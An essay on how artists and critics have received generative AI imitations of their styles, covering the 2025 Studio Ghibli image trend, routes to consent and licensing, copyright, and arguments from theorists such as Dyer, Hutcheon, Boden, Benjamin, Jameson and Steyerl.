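# Artists and machine pastiche: how artists have received generative AI that imitates their styles, and what consent and licensing require

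## What pastiche is and how models imitate an artist

A pastiche is a new work made openly in the manner of another artist or period. Painters, writers and composers have produced pastiches for centuries, usually after long study of the person they were imitating. Machine pastiche is a new image, story or song that a generative AI model produces in a particular artist's manner at a user's request. These models are trained on very large collections of pictures, text or sound, and anyone who can type a sentence can use them. Artists' reactions to machine pastiche range from pleasure to disgust. Many refuse any dealings with models that learned from their work without permission, and some would give permission for a fee.

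The best-known case began on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT. Within days, users were uploading family photographs and old internet memes and asking it to redraw them in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. O'Brien and Parvini (2025) interviewed an entrepreneur from near Aachen for *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images*. He had done this with a picture of his cat and was thinking of hanging the result on the wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait.

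OpenAI had set one limit in advance. The generator would refuse requests for the style of a living artist, though the company added that it "permits broader studio styles". That distinction is hard to defend in this case because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed its most famous films, was alive at 84, and the look people were asking for was largely his. Under the rule as worded, the generator should have refused a request naming Miyazaki but accepted one naming the studio. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* treated the refusal as the end of the craze, although OpenAI's previous image model had had the same rule since 2023. The craze continued, and in August 2026 GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend* still described the images as increasingly popular.

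The studio said little for more than a year. Then Goro Miyazaki, Hayao's son and also a Ghibli director, told Bloomberg, "We didn’t think much of it, to be honest." He added that it would be a problem if someone started making a lot of money from it. Toshio Suzuki, a producer and another of the founders, spoke to the Asahi Shimbun newspaper soon afterwards. *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend* (Zotomayor, 2026) reported that he had ignored the trend because he expected people to get bored. Baseel (2026), in *Ghibli’s Toshio Suzuki not impressed by generative AI images*, doubts that the boredom is as widespread as Suzuki believes. Baseel adds that Ghibli can raise money and attract the best animators on its reputation alone, so it can ignore a technology that puts pressure on other studios. The founders' calm is weak evidence of how less secure artists will fare.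 By contrast, Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing several makers of image generators, told O'Brien and Parvini in March 2025 that OpenAI was exploiting Ghibli's name, work and reputation to promote its own products.

Hayao Miyazaki's opinion of the trend is harder to establish. Journalists and fans have instead quoted something he said in 2016, "I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself." In its coverage of the launch, *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'*, 404 Media said he was talking about artificial intelligence. As late as July 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026) presented the quotation as his verdict on machine-made art in *QOTD by Studio Ghibli co-founder Hayao Miyazaki on AI*.

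The sentence comes from a documentary by NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Loveridge (2016) described the scene at the time in *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'*. A team from the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory showed Miyazaki and Suzuki a computer model of a human body. A program had learned to move the body forwards, and then faster, without accounting for anything like pain. The figure dragged itself along by its head, and the presenter suggested that such movements would suit zombies. Miyazaki answered with a story about a disabled friend who struggles even to do a high five, and said that whoever made such things "has no idea what pain is". The Star pointed out the mismatch within two weeks of the launch, in *AI coming for anime but Ghibli's Miyazaki irreplaceable, son says* (2025).

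The demonstration imitated no artist, and today's image generators did not yet exist. Miyazaki did say on the same occasion that he would never wish to use "this technology" in his work, and it is reasonable to guess that he would dislike image generators too. Suzuki now says that Miyazaki does not know what generative AI is, though Baseel suspects some exaggeration.

### Pastiche, copy, forgery, parody

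The French word *pastiche* comes from the Italian *pasticcio*, a pie with a mixed filling. In the eighteenth century, a pasticcio was also an opera assembled mostly from existing pieces, often by several composers; Handel made a number of them. Pastiche now means imitation of another artist's manner. *The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026), a study in which University of Bucharest researchers had ChatGPT imitate twelve living artists, draws from the etymology the idea that a pastiche makes something new out of recognisable elements without adding a new substance. The paper also notes that before postmodernism the word was a reproach, roughly equivalent to a lack of creativity. Postmodern artists and critics treated borrowing and quotation as legitimate, and as these methods gained respect, so did pastiche. Scholars now tend to see it as an acknowledgement of earlier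 work.

Pastiche is closely related to copying, forgery and parody, but differs from each. A copy reproduces an existing work, whereas a pastiche of Raphael is a picture that Raphael never painted. A forgery may also be a new picture, and may even look identical to a pastiche, but the forger passes it off as the master's own. A parody imitates in order to mock or comment, while a pastiche usually pays homage, though many parodies are affectionate too, so the distinction is not always sharp.

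Whether a machine pastiche is presented openly as an imitation depends on the person who publishes it. A Ghibli-style portrait of a cat deceives nobody. The same generator could produce a plausible "lost sketch" in a living illustrator's style, which would become a forgery if a seller offered it under the illustrator's name, even though the image itself would be the same.

Dinu and colleagues use the term more broadly. They list as pastiches Giorgio Vasari's imitations of Raphael and Michelangelo and the paintings of Caravaggio's followers, which fit the definition well. They also include Marcel Duchamp's *L.H.O.O.Q.* of 1919, a Mona Lisa with a moustache, and the work of Sherrie Levine, who is best known for photographing other people's photographs. Duchamp's picture is closer to parody and Levine's work to copying. The broad list matters for the argument about machines because ChatGPT is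 easier to defend as a successor to Duchamp than as a successor to a diligent follower of Caravaggio.

A pastiche borrows an artist's style, the recurring choices of colour, touch, composition, subject or voice by which people recognise the artist's work. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, use the term "signature style" for an individual artist's distinctive way of expressing themselves. They observe that a signature style may take years to develop and is hard to define or measure. They work at Sony AI, part of a group with large holdings in music and film, and their interest in control over style is partly commercial. Studio styles complicate consent because dozens of animators draw in the same style and no single person can claim it or give permission for its use.

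### Three routes to an imitation

A model can imitate an artist's style in three ways. The artist's works enter the process at a different point in each, so what the artist could agree to also differs.

In the Ghibli trend, the style came from training. The man from Aachen, for example, uploaded a photograph of his cat but no Ghibli picture. During training, a developer shows the model a very large number of images with their accompanying text, and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its output fits the descriptions better. When the same name repeatedly appears with pictures that have the same soft colours and rounded faces, the model comes to associate the name with those features. A user can then type the name to get those features in a picture of any subject.

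Outsiders can seldom tell whose works a model learned from. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a later version of the generator, the training data include publicly available information from the internet. The card lists no individual works and contains nothing on artists' styles, so an illustrator cannot use it to find out whether her drawings are in the data or whether the generator still refuses to imitate living artists. In 2025 OpenAI did not answer when O'Brien and Parvini asked whether it had a licence.

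An artist could give or withhold consent to such imitation at two moments. The first is training, when she could allow her works into the data or keep them out. Hutiri and colleagues object that this is a single all-or-nothing choice. Once a model has learned from the works, the artist has no direct control over who uses it, for what purpose or for how long, and developers can train later models on its output. Refusing is also difficult in practice, because copies of a well-known work are on many websites that the artist does not run.

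At the later moment, when the model is used, the artist could decide whether users may call up her style by name. Hutiri and colleagues use the request "Turn this image into a Ghibli anime style" to show how this might work. The uploaded photograph is the user's own, so they treat consent for it as given. "Anime" is a general category, so there is nobody to ask. "Ghibli" refers to one identifiable studio, which could state its conditions in a registry that the system consults before it generates anything. Under their proposal, the system would refuse by default any name missing from the registry. This is known as opt-in, because use begins only after the artist agrees. (Under opt-out, use goes ahead unless the artist objects.) But a user can describe watercolour skies, round-cheeked children and towering summer clouds without mentioning Ghibli, and a check for names will find nothing. The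 researchers concede that consent to generic requests is not feasible, and suggest steering users towards specific ones.

A user can also prompt the model with examples of the artist's work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that the image generator released that March could "take images as inputs and transform them". A user can therefore upload a painting and ask for another in the same style. The upload doesn't change the model's parameters and guides only the output of that session. This method suits most artists, because the model associates little with their names. With a famous painter, the two methods overlap, because the model combines the uploaded picture with whatever it learned in training. Dinu and colleagues worked from the artists' own images and asked for new pieces with a different composition and concept that a viewer should still recognise as the artist's.

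An artist who consents to prompting with examples allows a particular person to use particular works for a stated purpose, as the twelve artists in the Bucharest study did. If nobody asks her, she has little protection and will probably never hear of the use. A file that keeps crawlers off her website does not stop a user who already has the picture on a laptop. An artist who does consent should also ask what happens to the upload afterwards. OpenAI lists information that users provide among the sources of its training data, so a work shared for one experiment could be used to train a later model, depending on the terms of the account.

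Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small chosen set of works, such as everything one novelist has published. This changes the model's parameters and produces a specialised version that writes or draws in the artist's manner without any samples in the prompt. Fine-tuning takes more work than typing the artist's name, and it requires either a model that anyone can download and alter or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service.

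An ordinary licence, meaning permission to use a work on stated terms, fits fine-tuning most easily. The artist can identify the other party, the works used and the resulting model, so she can decide who may use that model, for how long, at what price and whether the owner must eventually delete it. Hutiri and colleagues do not discuss fine-tuning separately from training, but one of their complaints about training hardly applies to it. They argue that the value of a song or picture to people bears no direct relation to its value as one sample in a huge dataset. When a model is tuned on a single artist, her works are the reason for making it, which gives her bargaining power.

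Consent can also cover how people use the finished picture, however it was made. Hutiri and colleagues call this stage dissemination, and would let artists allow private use, say, while forbidding advertising. Goro Miyazaki, for example, objected to the prospect of someone profiting from the pictures, but not to the pictures themselves.

### What copyright protects

Copyright protects particular works, such as a film, a drawing or a recording, but generally not a style. A painter may imitate a living rival's manner, and a novelist may borrow another novelist's tone, without asking. Hutiri and colleagues summarise the traditional position that a later work may follow the style of an earlier one if it does not take significant or expressive portions of the earlier work. They conclude that copyright is unlikely to protect signature styles from generative AI either.

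Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer at Pryor Cashman, gave O'Brien and Parvini the same general rule but warned that people who say "style" sometimes mean specific elements of a work. He suggested that one could freeze a frame of *Howl's Moving Castle* and find identical or substantially similar elements in a generated image. By that reasoning, a picture of a large-eyed cat in a painted meadow borrows only a style, while a picture of Totoro in the same meadow reproduces a film character and is much riskier to publish.

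The rule on style applies to a model's output, so it also doesn't settle whether training is legal. To train or fine-tune a model, a developer first has to copy the works themselves, which are protected. Whether that copying needs a licence depends on the country. In the United States, the dispute is over fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore have rules on text and data mining, the copying of works for computer analysis. Courts are still deciding the cases. An artist may therefore have a claim over the copying of her drawings but none over a new drawing that looks like hers, even if she loses a commission to it. Ortiz's complaint about Ghibli's name and reputation falls largely under trade mark and publicity rights, not copyright.

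### Enthusiasm, disappointment and disillusionment

Dinu and colleagues end their paper by claiming that art theorists respond to machine pastiche by wavering between enthusiasm at a convincing copy, disappointment at the absence of originality, and disillusionment at the sight of "a dry simulacrum". A simulacrum looks like the original but lacks what gave the original its meaning. They make the claim in part of one sentence, without naming any theorists or giving a reference, so it is useful for sorting opinions but isn't evidence that particular critics hold them.

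Enthusiasts judge a picture by its likeness to the artist's style. They like new pictures that pass as that style, so "copy" is a loose word here, and the Bucharest prompt expressly forbade copying. The owner of the cat in Aachen, who said that he "really fell in love with the result", is a typical example.

Machine pastiche disappoints viewers who look for something the artist had not already done. This is an old complaint about all pastiche, and a defender of the machines can fairly reply that it also applied to Caravaggio's followers. A critic would likely answer that a human imitator at least chose whom to follow and had some reason for it.

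Viewers become disillusioned only after they have taken the picture for the real thing, looked longer, and found none of the thought or experience that the style used to express. Suzuki's reaction falls somewhere between disappointment and disillusionment. He told the Asahi Shimbun that AI can produce certain kinds of animation, but that viewers see through it and that it is "not interesting or compelling".

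Dinu and colleagues write both that the predicament "divides" theorists and that theorists oscillate, so it is unclear whether they mean three camps or one critic who moves between three reactions. Either is possible, as a person can enjoy a Ghibli portrait and later find it hollow. But all three reactions are judgements of the finished picture, so none of them covers Ortiz's objection, which is about artists' work and livelihoods and applies equally to good and bad pictures.

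## The case for welcoming machine pastiche

Many artists learned by imitating others, and people who welcome machine pastiche often begin their argument with this point. Giorgio Vasari, the sixteenth-century painter who wrote the *Lives of the Artists*, recalled that as young men in Rome he and his friend Francesco Salviati drew different works by day and copied each other's drawings at night, so that both had drawings of them all. Vasari's own paintings owe a great deal to Raphael and Michelangelo. In the early twentieth century, Marcel Proust published pastiches of Balzac, Flaubert and others, and he recommended the exercise to writers as a way to rid themselves of an admired author's voice.

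This argument is a weaker defence of models than it looks, because long copying changed Vasari's own hand and eye, and typing a request does not do that for the user. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a picture in Raphael's manner is more like a patron commissioning Raphael than a pupil learning from him.

Homage is a better precedent for machine pastiche. Caravaggio ran no school, yet painters across Europe took up his dark backgrounds and hard side light, partly from admiration and partly because such pictures sold. Carlo Cesare Malvasia, a seventeenth-century biographer, wrote that Caravaggio accused Guido Reni of stealing his style. Supporters of machine pastiche can point out that painting benefited from the imitation, whether or not it was theft.

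More recent artists have made borrowing their subject. In 1981 Sherrie Levine photographed reproductions of Walker Evans's pictures of poor Alabama farmers and exhibited the results as *After Walker Evans*. The British painter Glenn Brown reworks portraits by Frank Auerbach, who laid on paint in thick ridges, and paints the ridges as illusions on a smooth surface. In 2004 the Romanian artist Ciprian Mureșan remade Maurizio Cattelan's sculpture of Pope John Paul II struck down by a meteorite. Mureșan replaced the Pope with the head of the Romanian Orthodox Church and called the work *The End of the Five-Year Plan*, a reference to communist economic planning.

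Dinu and colleagues place all three in the history of pastiche, along with Mureșan's works after the Renaissance painter Andrea Mantegna. The twelve artists they recruited for ChatGPT to imitate included Mureșan and his compatriot Ion Grigorescu, who has made works after the Swiss outsider artist Adolf Wölfli. Artists who practise pastiche may still dislike being imitated, and the twelve gave the machine's versions low marks on average. Human pastiche has also led to disputes over money. The illustrator Anthony Roberts sued Brown over a painting in the 2000 Turner Prize exhibition that closely followed Roberts's cover for a science-fiction novel, and the two settled out of court.

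### Two defences of imitation

Richard Dyer, a British film scholar, wrote the fullest modern defence of the form in *Pastiche* (2007). He defines a pastiche as an imitation that its audience is meant to recognise as one. The film historian Ian Christie, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education in *With a knowing glance behind* (2007), counts thirteen senses of the word that Dyer distinguishes. Dyer's main argument is that audiences can be moved by a work while knowing it is an imitation, though critics often assume that this knowledge must keep them emotionally distant.

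Dyer's best example is *Far from Heaven* (2002), in which Todd Haynes imitates the glossy melodramas that Douglas Sirk directed in the 1950s, above all *All That Heaven Allows*. Grant's *All That Pastiche Allows* (2012) sets the opening titles of the two films side by side in a video. Haynes keeps Sirk's colours, music and manners, but his housewife has a gay husband and falls in love with her Black gardener, which no Hollywood studio of Sirk's day would have filmed openly. Dyer admits that the film first moved him to tears. He argues that the borrowed style lets viewers imagine the repression of the period and feel how hard it is to imagine. At its best, he writes in a passage that Grant quotes, pastiche can "enable us to know ourselves affectively as historical beings".

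This partly applies to the Ghibli portraits. A person who grew up on *My Neighbor Totoro* and sees the family cat in those colours may feel a real connection to childhood, even knowing that the picture isn't a Ghibli drawing. But Haynes's film gets its effect from the contrast between a 1950s style and a story that style had excluded, and most Ghibli portraits have no such contrast.

Linda Hutcheon, a Canadian literary theorist, is a more awkward ally, because the form she defends is parody. In *A Theory of Parody* (1985), she defines it as "repetition with critical distance" and rejects the idea that it has to ridicule anything. She notes that the Greek prefix *para* can mean "beside" as well as "against", and that a parody can express anything from admiration to contempt for its source. She traces the modern distrust of such borrowing to the Romantics, who prized individual genius, and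 suspects that a growing market in literature as private property contributed. Renaissance writers such as Ben Jonson had treated imitating earlier works as part of a poet's labour.

Hutcheon argues that pastiche stresses likeness, while parody stresses difference. By that test Levine and Mureșan made parodies, and much of the prestige that enthusiasts claim for pastiche belongs to parody. Hutcheon also requires that someone intend the reference, and that the audience recognise the intention and know the earlier work well enough to compare the two. If the audience misses the reference, the second layer of meaning is lost.

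### Creativity by combination

The disappointed viewer wants something the artist had not already done. Enthusiasts can answer with the work of Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later essays, she called an idea creative if it was new, surprising and valuable, even if it was new only to the person who had it. She distinguished three ways of reaching such ideas. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or a collage does. Exploration finds new possibilities within existing rules, such as those of a painting style or a kind of sonnet. Transformation changes the rules to make previously unthinkable ideas possible, as when Schoenberg gave up the home key.

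In Boden's scheme, a cat in the Ghibli style is combination, because it joins two familiar things, and a new landscape that Ghibli's own background painters might have produced is exploration. Neither is transformation, which would change the rules of the style. A critic who calls machine pastiche unoriginal is asking for transformation, which most human painters never achieve either. Boden did not consider combination worthless, and the idea that a pastiche makes something new from recognisable ingredients fits her scheme.

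Boden expected value to be the harder part of her definition to program, because making computers generate new ideas would be easier than making them judge which ideas were any good. In machine pastiche the user often does much of the judging, by rejecting most of the results and keeping one. Boden treated whether a computer could "really" be creative as a separate, philosophical question, and a defender of machine pastiche can leave it open as long as a person is choosing.

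### Artists who offer their own style

Some artists have invited others to imitate them with AI. In 2021 the American composer Holly Herndon and her partner, Mat Dryhurst, released Holly+, a model of Herndon's singing voice. Anyone could upload a recording and get back a version in her voice. Herndon argued that a voice is communal, since people learn to speak and sing by copying others. She also thought machines would be used to imitate voices whatever singers did, and that it was better to set terms for this than to wait. For the 2024 Whitney Biennial in New York, the pair made an image model that added Herndon's red hair and other features to whatever image a visitor requested. Users of these tools make the pastiches, but Herndon and Dryhurst designed the projects, which are about who owns a likeness once anyone can produce it.

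Es Devlin, a British artist and stage designer, took a similar step in May 2026 with *A National Portrait* at London's National Portrait Gallery. Any adult in the United Kingdom could photograph their own face and receive an animated portrait in the style of Devlin's charcoal and chalk drawings, with up to five attempts. Those who agreed joined a changing group portrait on display until 27 October. Devlin wanted to put a divided country into one picture. She could not have drawn everyone herself, and The Star's *UK artist seeks selfies for AI-generated 'national portrait'* (2026) pointed out that the work would have been impossible without AI. She also led accompanying workshops where people drew one another by hand, which gave them some of the learning that prompting leaves out.

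In Creative Bloq's *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits*, the journalist Tom May judged Es Devlin's project ethical on balance, because the model had learned from her own drawings and the gallery named her as the artist. Google collaborated on the work, and its *Es Devlin’s ‘A National Portrait’ for the National Portrait Gallery* (2026) lists the Gemini Image model, a general-purpose image generator, among the components. This complicates May's judgment, because Devlin's consent covers the style that visitors see but not the pictures by other people from which a general model learns to draw a face. May himself worried that a respected gallery might make less scrupulous projects look normal.

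### Belfast and the letter to the Pope

The reception was much harsher in Belfast that summer. *Beneath the Surface*, a show by nine photography graduates of Ulster University, ran at the Belfast Exposed gallery from 4 June to 23 July, according to Belfast Photo Festival's *Beneath The Surface* (2026). One of the nine, Johnny Sheridan, used a general-purpose image generator to make *Galatea*, a series of staged scenes about a man's failing romance with a robot girlfriend. The title comes from the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who fell in love with his statue. Sheridan wanted to ask whether AI worsens misogyny or only reflects it.

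Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*, also by May, describes what followed. Photographers and artists, including Chloe Austin and Brendan Harkin, objected that such work had no place in a photography gallery. Others online demanded the work's removal, an apology and a boycott. The gallery's chief executive, Deirdre Robb, defended the series as satire. On 22 July the gallery stated that the views and methods on show were the artists' own, and two days later it held a public panel with Robb, two members of the Northern Ireland Assembly and the head of the degree course.

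May found the pictures funny and well made, but thought the objectors had a real grievance because the software had learned from work taken without permission or payment. He pointed out that other AI exhibitions had caused no such row. Refik Anadol's installation at the Guggenheim Bilbao, for example, used a model trained on 35 million architectural images that Anadol's studio had compiled. The comparison suggests that many opponents care more about where the training data came from than about the use of a machine. But it is only suggestive, because compiling images is not the same as licensing them, and synthetic photographs are a more sensitive matter in a photography gallery than in a hall of projections.

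In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote on social media that there was "an ontological difference, even before an aesthetic one" between art and what machines generate, meaning that the two would be different kinds of thing even if nobody could tell them apart. Sarp Kerem Yavuz, an artist who uses AI tools, replied in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (2026). He described AI as the latest in a line of inventions that began with the brush. He argued that a camera on auto-focus can also take a careless picture, and that "we choose to what degree we control our tools".

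Yavuz's examples suit that point well. Richard Mosse photographed fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film that the American military had developed to detect camouflage. The film turned the greenery pink, which made the portraits strange and theatrical. Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from screenshots of Google Street View, whose cameras had no artistic purpose. Yavuz asks whether the Pope would have to deny that Rafman's work is art.

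The examples do less to answer the Pope's other point, that the machine's results rest on "millions of images created by others", because Mosse's film was not trained on other photographers' work. Yavuz also overstates the Church's position when he calls it anti-AI. Smithsonian Magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial* describes the Pope's letter of May 2026 as a call to use the technology responsibly, with warnings about its moral and artistic limits. The Vatican's exhibition in Venice that year included Brian Eno (The Art Newspaper, 2026), who has spent decades making music with systems that run without him.

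### Who means the reference

These examples don't fully answer one objection from critics. Haynes knew Sirk's films and chose to imitate their style for a reason, which viewers can ask about, but a model has no opinion of Sirk. If a pastiche matters because someone acknowledges a source and means something by the reference, a machine's version seems to lack what makes pastiche matter.

The usual reply is that the person prompting can supply both the intention and the acknowledgement. Levine is the best precedent. Photographing a photograph takes very little labour, and almost everything of interest in *After Walker Evans* lies in her decision to do so and in the title that names her source. If that is enough for Levine, it should be enough for someone with a prompt. Hutcheon's condition supports the same conclusion, since audiences can only infer an intention from the work and its setting,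 and they can do that whatever tool the artist used. For the NI Science Festival, the ArtisAnn Gallery in Belfast met the demand for acknowledgement by having AI make works in the style of well-known artists and hanging them beside works by the artists themselves.

The reply holds when the user knows the source, names it or can count on viewers to recognise it, and has a purpose that a different source would not have served. The man from Aachen met the first two requirements, and his purpose was to have a charming picture of his cat. That makes for slight pastiche, but people have always made slight pastiches by hand. The Bucharest experiment fell short because the researchers told ChatGPT, "Do not question the aesthetic behind it", which ruled out the kind of comment that Levine or Mureșan makes. The poor marks show how a model performed under that instruction, and are weak evidence of what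 an artist with an idea could do with the model.

The reply fails when the reference comes from the model and the user does not notice. *It took far more than pressing a button*, in Digital Camera World, expresses dislike of generative AI but accepts that Sheridan's prompting was creative work. It compares his robot's yellow outfit to *Kill Bill* and raises the possibility that the software drew on the film, in which Quentin Tarantino dressed his heroine in yellow as a tribute to Bruce Lee. If Sheridan asked for the resemblance, he made a good joke by dressing his compliant robot girlfriend as a woman who sets out to kill her former lover. If the model added it unasked, nobody was making a joke or paying tribute to Tarantino or Lee. The picture would look the same either way, so viewers would need Sheridan to tell them whether he intended the reference.

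## The case that machine pastiche is empty

Critics who call machine pastiche empty may be disappointed that it is unoriginal, or disillusioned because it resembles an artist's work but lacks whatever makes that work matter. They don't always notice which complaint they are making. If a model produced a Ghibli landscape containing an idea that nobody at the studio had ever had, the first complaint would no longer apply, but the second still could.

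### Nothing new

The more original a picture is, the less it is a pastiche, so no pastiche can fully satisfy the disappointed viewer. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in *Back to Back with a Copy*, which repeats the Bucharest experiment with Google's Gemini. They used software to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the imitation and the original. They interpreted a long distance as originality at the expense of pastiche, and a short one as something close to copying. Distance is a crude measure of originality, though, because a botched imitation is also far from the original.

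Since the complaint applies to handmade pastiche too, critics can narrow it by asking what the imitator does next. Proust went on from his pastiches to write *In Search of Lost Time*. Jusepe de Ribera began as a follower of Caravaggio and later developed his own style.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued that DALL·E 3, the image generator OpenAI released in 2023, could come up with "Shrimp Jesus", a type of absurd picture of Christ merged with prawns that spread on Facebook, because it had got stuck on that look and kept repeating it, but that it could not come up with a response once people were bored. But the people typing the requests can supply the response, because they do get bored and ask for something else. A system that kept track of what it and others had already made might also manage it. The narrower complaint is about a culture in which imitation stops being a stage that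 artists pass through, and it gives little reason to fault any single picture.

### The object and its history

Most versions of the complaint that machine pastiche is empty owe something to Walter Benjamin, the German critic who wrote *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* in the mid-1930s. Benjamin used the word "aura" for the authority an artwork has because it exists in one place and has come through a particular history of owners, repairs and decay. Even a perfect photograph of an altarpiece lacks this. He added that a medieval Madonna became "authentic" only over the centuries after it was painted. Benjamin also saw some good in the loss of aura, because aura had tied art to ritual and privilege. He hoped that film, which reached a mass audience, could serve a more democratic politics.

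Benjamin's idea of aura helps critics of machine pastiche less than they might expect. Aura belongs to an object, and a machine imitation of an artist's style doesn't change the objects the artist made. Film was his main example of an art without aura, because copying is built into the way people make and show it. A viewer who finds an AI-generated portrait in the Ghibli style hollow beside *My Neighbor Totoro* is comparing two works that lack aura in his sense, though the studio's hand-painted backgrounds have it.

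The argument fits painting better. Wasielewski (2025), in *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, declines to call generated images pictures because they have no physical form. But anyone can print one. If the man from Aachen hangs a print of his cat on the wall and his grandchildren inherit it, the print will acquire a history much as Benjamin's Madonna did.

### Blank parody

In *Postmodernism, or the Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism* (1984), the American critic Fredric Jameson traced the loss to the wider culture. In his account, the great modernists had styles distinctive enough to mock, such as Faulkner's long, breathless sentences. The mockery worked because readers had a shared idea of normal language to compare them with. Society then split into so many private and professional jargons that no normal language remained. Imitation continued without a joke or a target, and Jameson called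 the result pastiche, or "blank parody, a statue with blind eyeballs". He thought that artists who could no longer have a personal style could only imitate the styles of the past.

Jameson compares two pictures of shoes to show what pastiche loses. Van Gogh painted a worn pair that Jameson places in a world of rural poverty and exhausting work. He argues that the painting becomes mere decoration unless viewers mentally reconstruct that world. Andy Warhol's *Diamond Dust Shoes* shows a random collection of shoes that Jameson cannot connect to anyone's life. He saw the same loss in nostalgia films, which convey "1950s-ness" through clothes and glossy surfaces without showing much of the 1950s.

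"Ghibli-ness" works in a similar way. Miyazaki made *Howl's Moving Castle* while angry about the invasion of Iraq, and the film shows pretty towns being bombed. In March 2025 the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a weeping woman in handcuffs beside an immigration officer. It was mocking the woman, and it used Miyazaki's style only for its softness, without commenting on him.

The Bucharest researchers found a case that illustrates Jameson's argument well. In *Pioneers*, Ciprian Mureșan mocked Romanian propaganda of the 1980s by showing communist youths as rebels and villains. When asked for new work in the same spirit, ChatGPT and Gemini each produced patriotic young drummers, replacing the parody with the kind of propaganda it mocked. This is only one artwork, however, and the prompt told both models not to question the artist's aesthetic. They might have kept the irony if a user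 had explained it.

Jameson's theory has two weaknesses as a case against machines. He was writing about human artists, and if the whole culture produces blank parody, he gives no reason to prefer the handmade kind. He also believed that unmistakable personal styles were disappearing, but the Ghibli craze depended on a style that millions of people recognised at a glance and whose main author was alive.

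Eagleton, in *Capitalism, Modernism and Postmodernism*, accepted Jameson's point about pastiche but thought that postmodern culture did contain a kind of barely conscious parody of the revolutionary art of the early twentieth century. The artists who made that art had wanted to dissolve the boundary between art and life, and commerce had now done so. If Eagleton is right, a work can be a parody without anyone intending it, and a Ghibli meme may be less blank than it looks.

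### The simulacrum

Jameson took the word "simulacrum" to mean an exact copy of something that never existed. The French sociologist Jean Baudrillard built a theory on it in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). He described four stages in which an image first reflects reality, then distorts it, then hides its absence, and finally has no relation to it at all. Wasielewski draws briefly on Baudrillard when she argues that a generated image of a cat or a chair does not depict any individual cat or chair that existed.

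A generated face belonging to nobody is a fair example of Baudrillard's last stage, but a machine pastiche doesn't fit it, because the pastiche refers to an artist whose work people can go and see. Dinu and colleagues meant something milder when they wrote of a "dry simulacrum". A strict follower of Baudrillard could not be disillusioned by a simulacrum, because Baudrillard thought there was no longer any point in comparing it with an original.

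Baudrillard's remarks on the Lascaux caves are more useful here. The French authorities closed the caves to the public to protect the prehistoric paintings, and visitors see a replica nearby. Baudrillard thought the mere existence of the replica made both caves artificial. By the same reasoning, machine pastiche damages the original work. After people have seen enough AI-generated Ghibli portraits, a frame from *Spirited Away* may start to look like another one. Researchers could test this, unlike most of Baudrillard's theory.

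### Style as a setting, and the average picture

Reification means treating an abstraction, or a relationship between people, as if it were a thing. Jameson used the word for what happens to Van Gogh's shoes when viewers forget the peasants, and Wasielewski applied it to image generators in the title of a 2024 article, *The Reification of Style in AI Image Generation*. Art historians grew wary of "style" from the 1960s, partly because earlier scholars had used it to rank peoples and periods. *The Automation of Style* (Palmer and Sluis, 2024) observes that generators have made this outdated idea important again, as an effect that users call up without its history. According to the account of a 2025 workshop in *Research Stay at Uppsala University*, art historians argue over style as a marker of context, authorship and meaning, while in text-to-image systems it is a set of statistical correlations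 that can be moved from one picture to another.

Wasielewski's 2025 essay connects this to how the systems work. Many of them rely on CLIP, a model that places words and images in a single mathematical space, so that typing a name can steer a picture. She considers the resulting image collective, a condensation of the whole body of data, even though it looks singular. Unlike the statistics from a large medical trial, she argues, the image has no individual cases behind it that a researcher could go back and examine.

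People treated style as a thing in itself long before computers, for example by selling Impressionism on biscuit tins. Generators go further by making style a setting that anyone can apply to any subject. Wasielewski's point about lost cases applies less to a model fine-tuned on one photographer's archive, because the works behind the style are easy to list.

In *Mean Images* (Steyerl, 2023), the German artist and film-maker Hito Steyerl objects that statistical image generators treat the individual as noise. She found photographs of herself using Have I Been Trained?, a tool by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst for searching the 5.8 billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion. She then asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl". The face it produced was unflattering and of uncertain age, and she took it as an approximation of how society sees her. Such images, she writes,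 "replace likenesses with likelinesses". She compares them to the work of Francis Galton, the Victorian eugenicist who laid photographs of faces over one another to produce portraits of supposed criminal or racial types.

Averaging many pictures produces a blur, as in Galton's composites, but a generator returns one sharp image from a range of likely ones. Steyerl partly concedes this when she notes that the results often drift towards extremes, such as impossibly thin bodies, which she calls a paradox. "Typical" is probably a better word than "average" for what she dislikes.

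Aperture's *Generative Style* (2024) shows that the mediocrity varies with the model. The photography magazine asked several systems for a photo of a farmer by Dorothea Lange, who documented rural poverty in the Depression. A commercial web service returned a bland, attractive farmer suited to a wine label. Stable Diffusion XL's picture reflected the basics of Lange's world, and models fine-tuned on a single photographer's work produced much less generic pictures. Steyerl therefore describes the default product accurately, but she has not shown that machine pastiche must be mediocre. She also objects that the people who made the training images received nothing.

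### Whose intention is missing?

Many critics would say machine pastiche is empty because it lacks intention. They need to specify whose intention they mean, since a user can supply one that the model lacks, as Levine did with a camera. They would do better to ask how much of the picture the user's intention accounts for.

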